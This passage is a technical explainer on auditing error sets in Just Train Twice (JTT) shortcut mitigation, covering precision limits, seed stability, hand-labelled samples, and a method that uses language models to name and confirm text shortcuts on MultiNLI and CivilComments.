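The size of the error set limits its precision. If a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the training data and the error set makes up a share $s$, precision can't exceed $\pi/s$. A group with 1% of the data can therefore make up at most about 3% of MultiNLI's error set. The error set's class mix is just as informative. On CivilComments, it would have shown that JTT was doing little more than balancing the classes.

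The engineer can also train the identification model with several random seeds and stopping times, and compare the errors. On UrbanCars, training for a second epoch changed which shortcut JTT corrected, so the two error sets probably differed a lot. Large changes are a warning, but a stable error set can still be a poor one, because a decent model will misclassify the same wrongly labelled images in every run.

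Labelling a small sample by hand is more informative. An engineer who labelled 100 random images from the Waterbirds error set could estimate its precision for the two minority groups (about 46%) to within 10 percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate, because 100 random images from the rest of the training set would contain only about three minority images.

The same sample can reveal wrong class labels, as Chen and colleagues found when they checked 100 outliers in FEVER. Under the simple noise model, once mislabeled examples from the Waterbirds majority groups make up about 17% of the error set, they outweigh the correctly labeled ones in those groups at $\lambda=100$. JTT tolerated more noise than that model predicts, so this figure is a reason to try a lower $\lambda$ rather than a firm limit.

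### Naming the shortcut in words

A hand-labelled sample helps only if the engineer knows which attribute to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that search for text:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and repeat the test on separate data to weed out coincidences.
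3. For each remaining pattern, the method checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing their meaning, and a second one checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut.
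5. The code sorts the training data into groups, which deep feature reweighting uses to retrain the last layer.

The third and fourth steps matter because a pattern can correlate with a label without affecting the classifier. On MultiNLI, the method confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT but only six for RoBERTa. On sentiment data it confirmed none, and correcting for the unconfirmed patterns didn't help.

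The confirmed patterns included negation words and word overlap between the two sentences. Retraining on the resulting groups raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to defeat the overlap shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava describe this as independent rediscovery, but both shortcuts are well known from published research, and the language model's training data may have included that research. A dataset with undocumented shortcuts would be a harder test.

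On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups. That is less than 1 point above JTT's published result and less than 3 points above class balancing, so the main benefit there may be a readable description of the shortcut.

With such a description, an engineer could also audit an error set by running the code on every training example and calculating precision and recall for the groups it defines, without asking anyone to label them. This works only for patterns that code can detect in text. Detecting a forest behind a gull would require an image classifier, whose mistakes would affect the audit.
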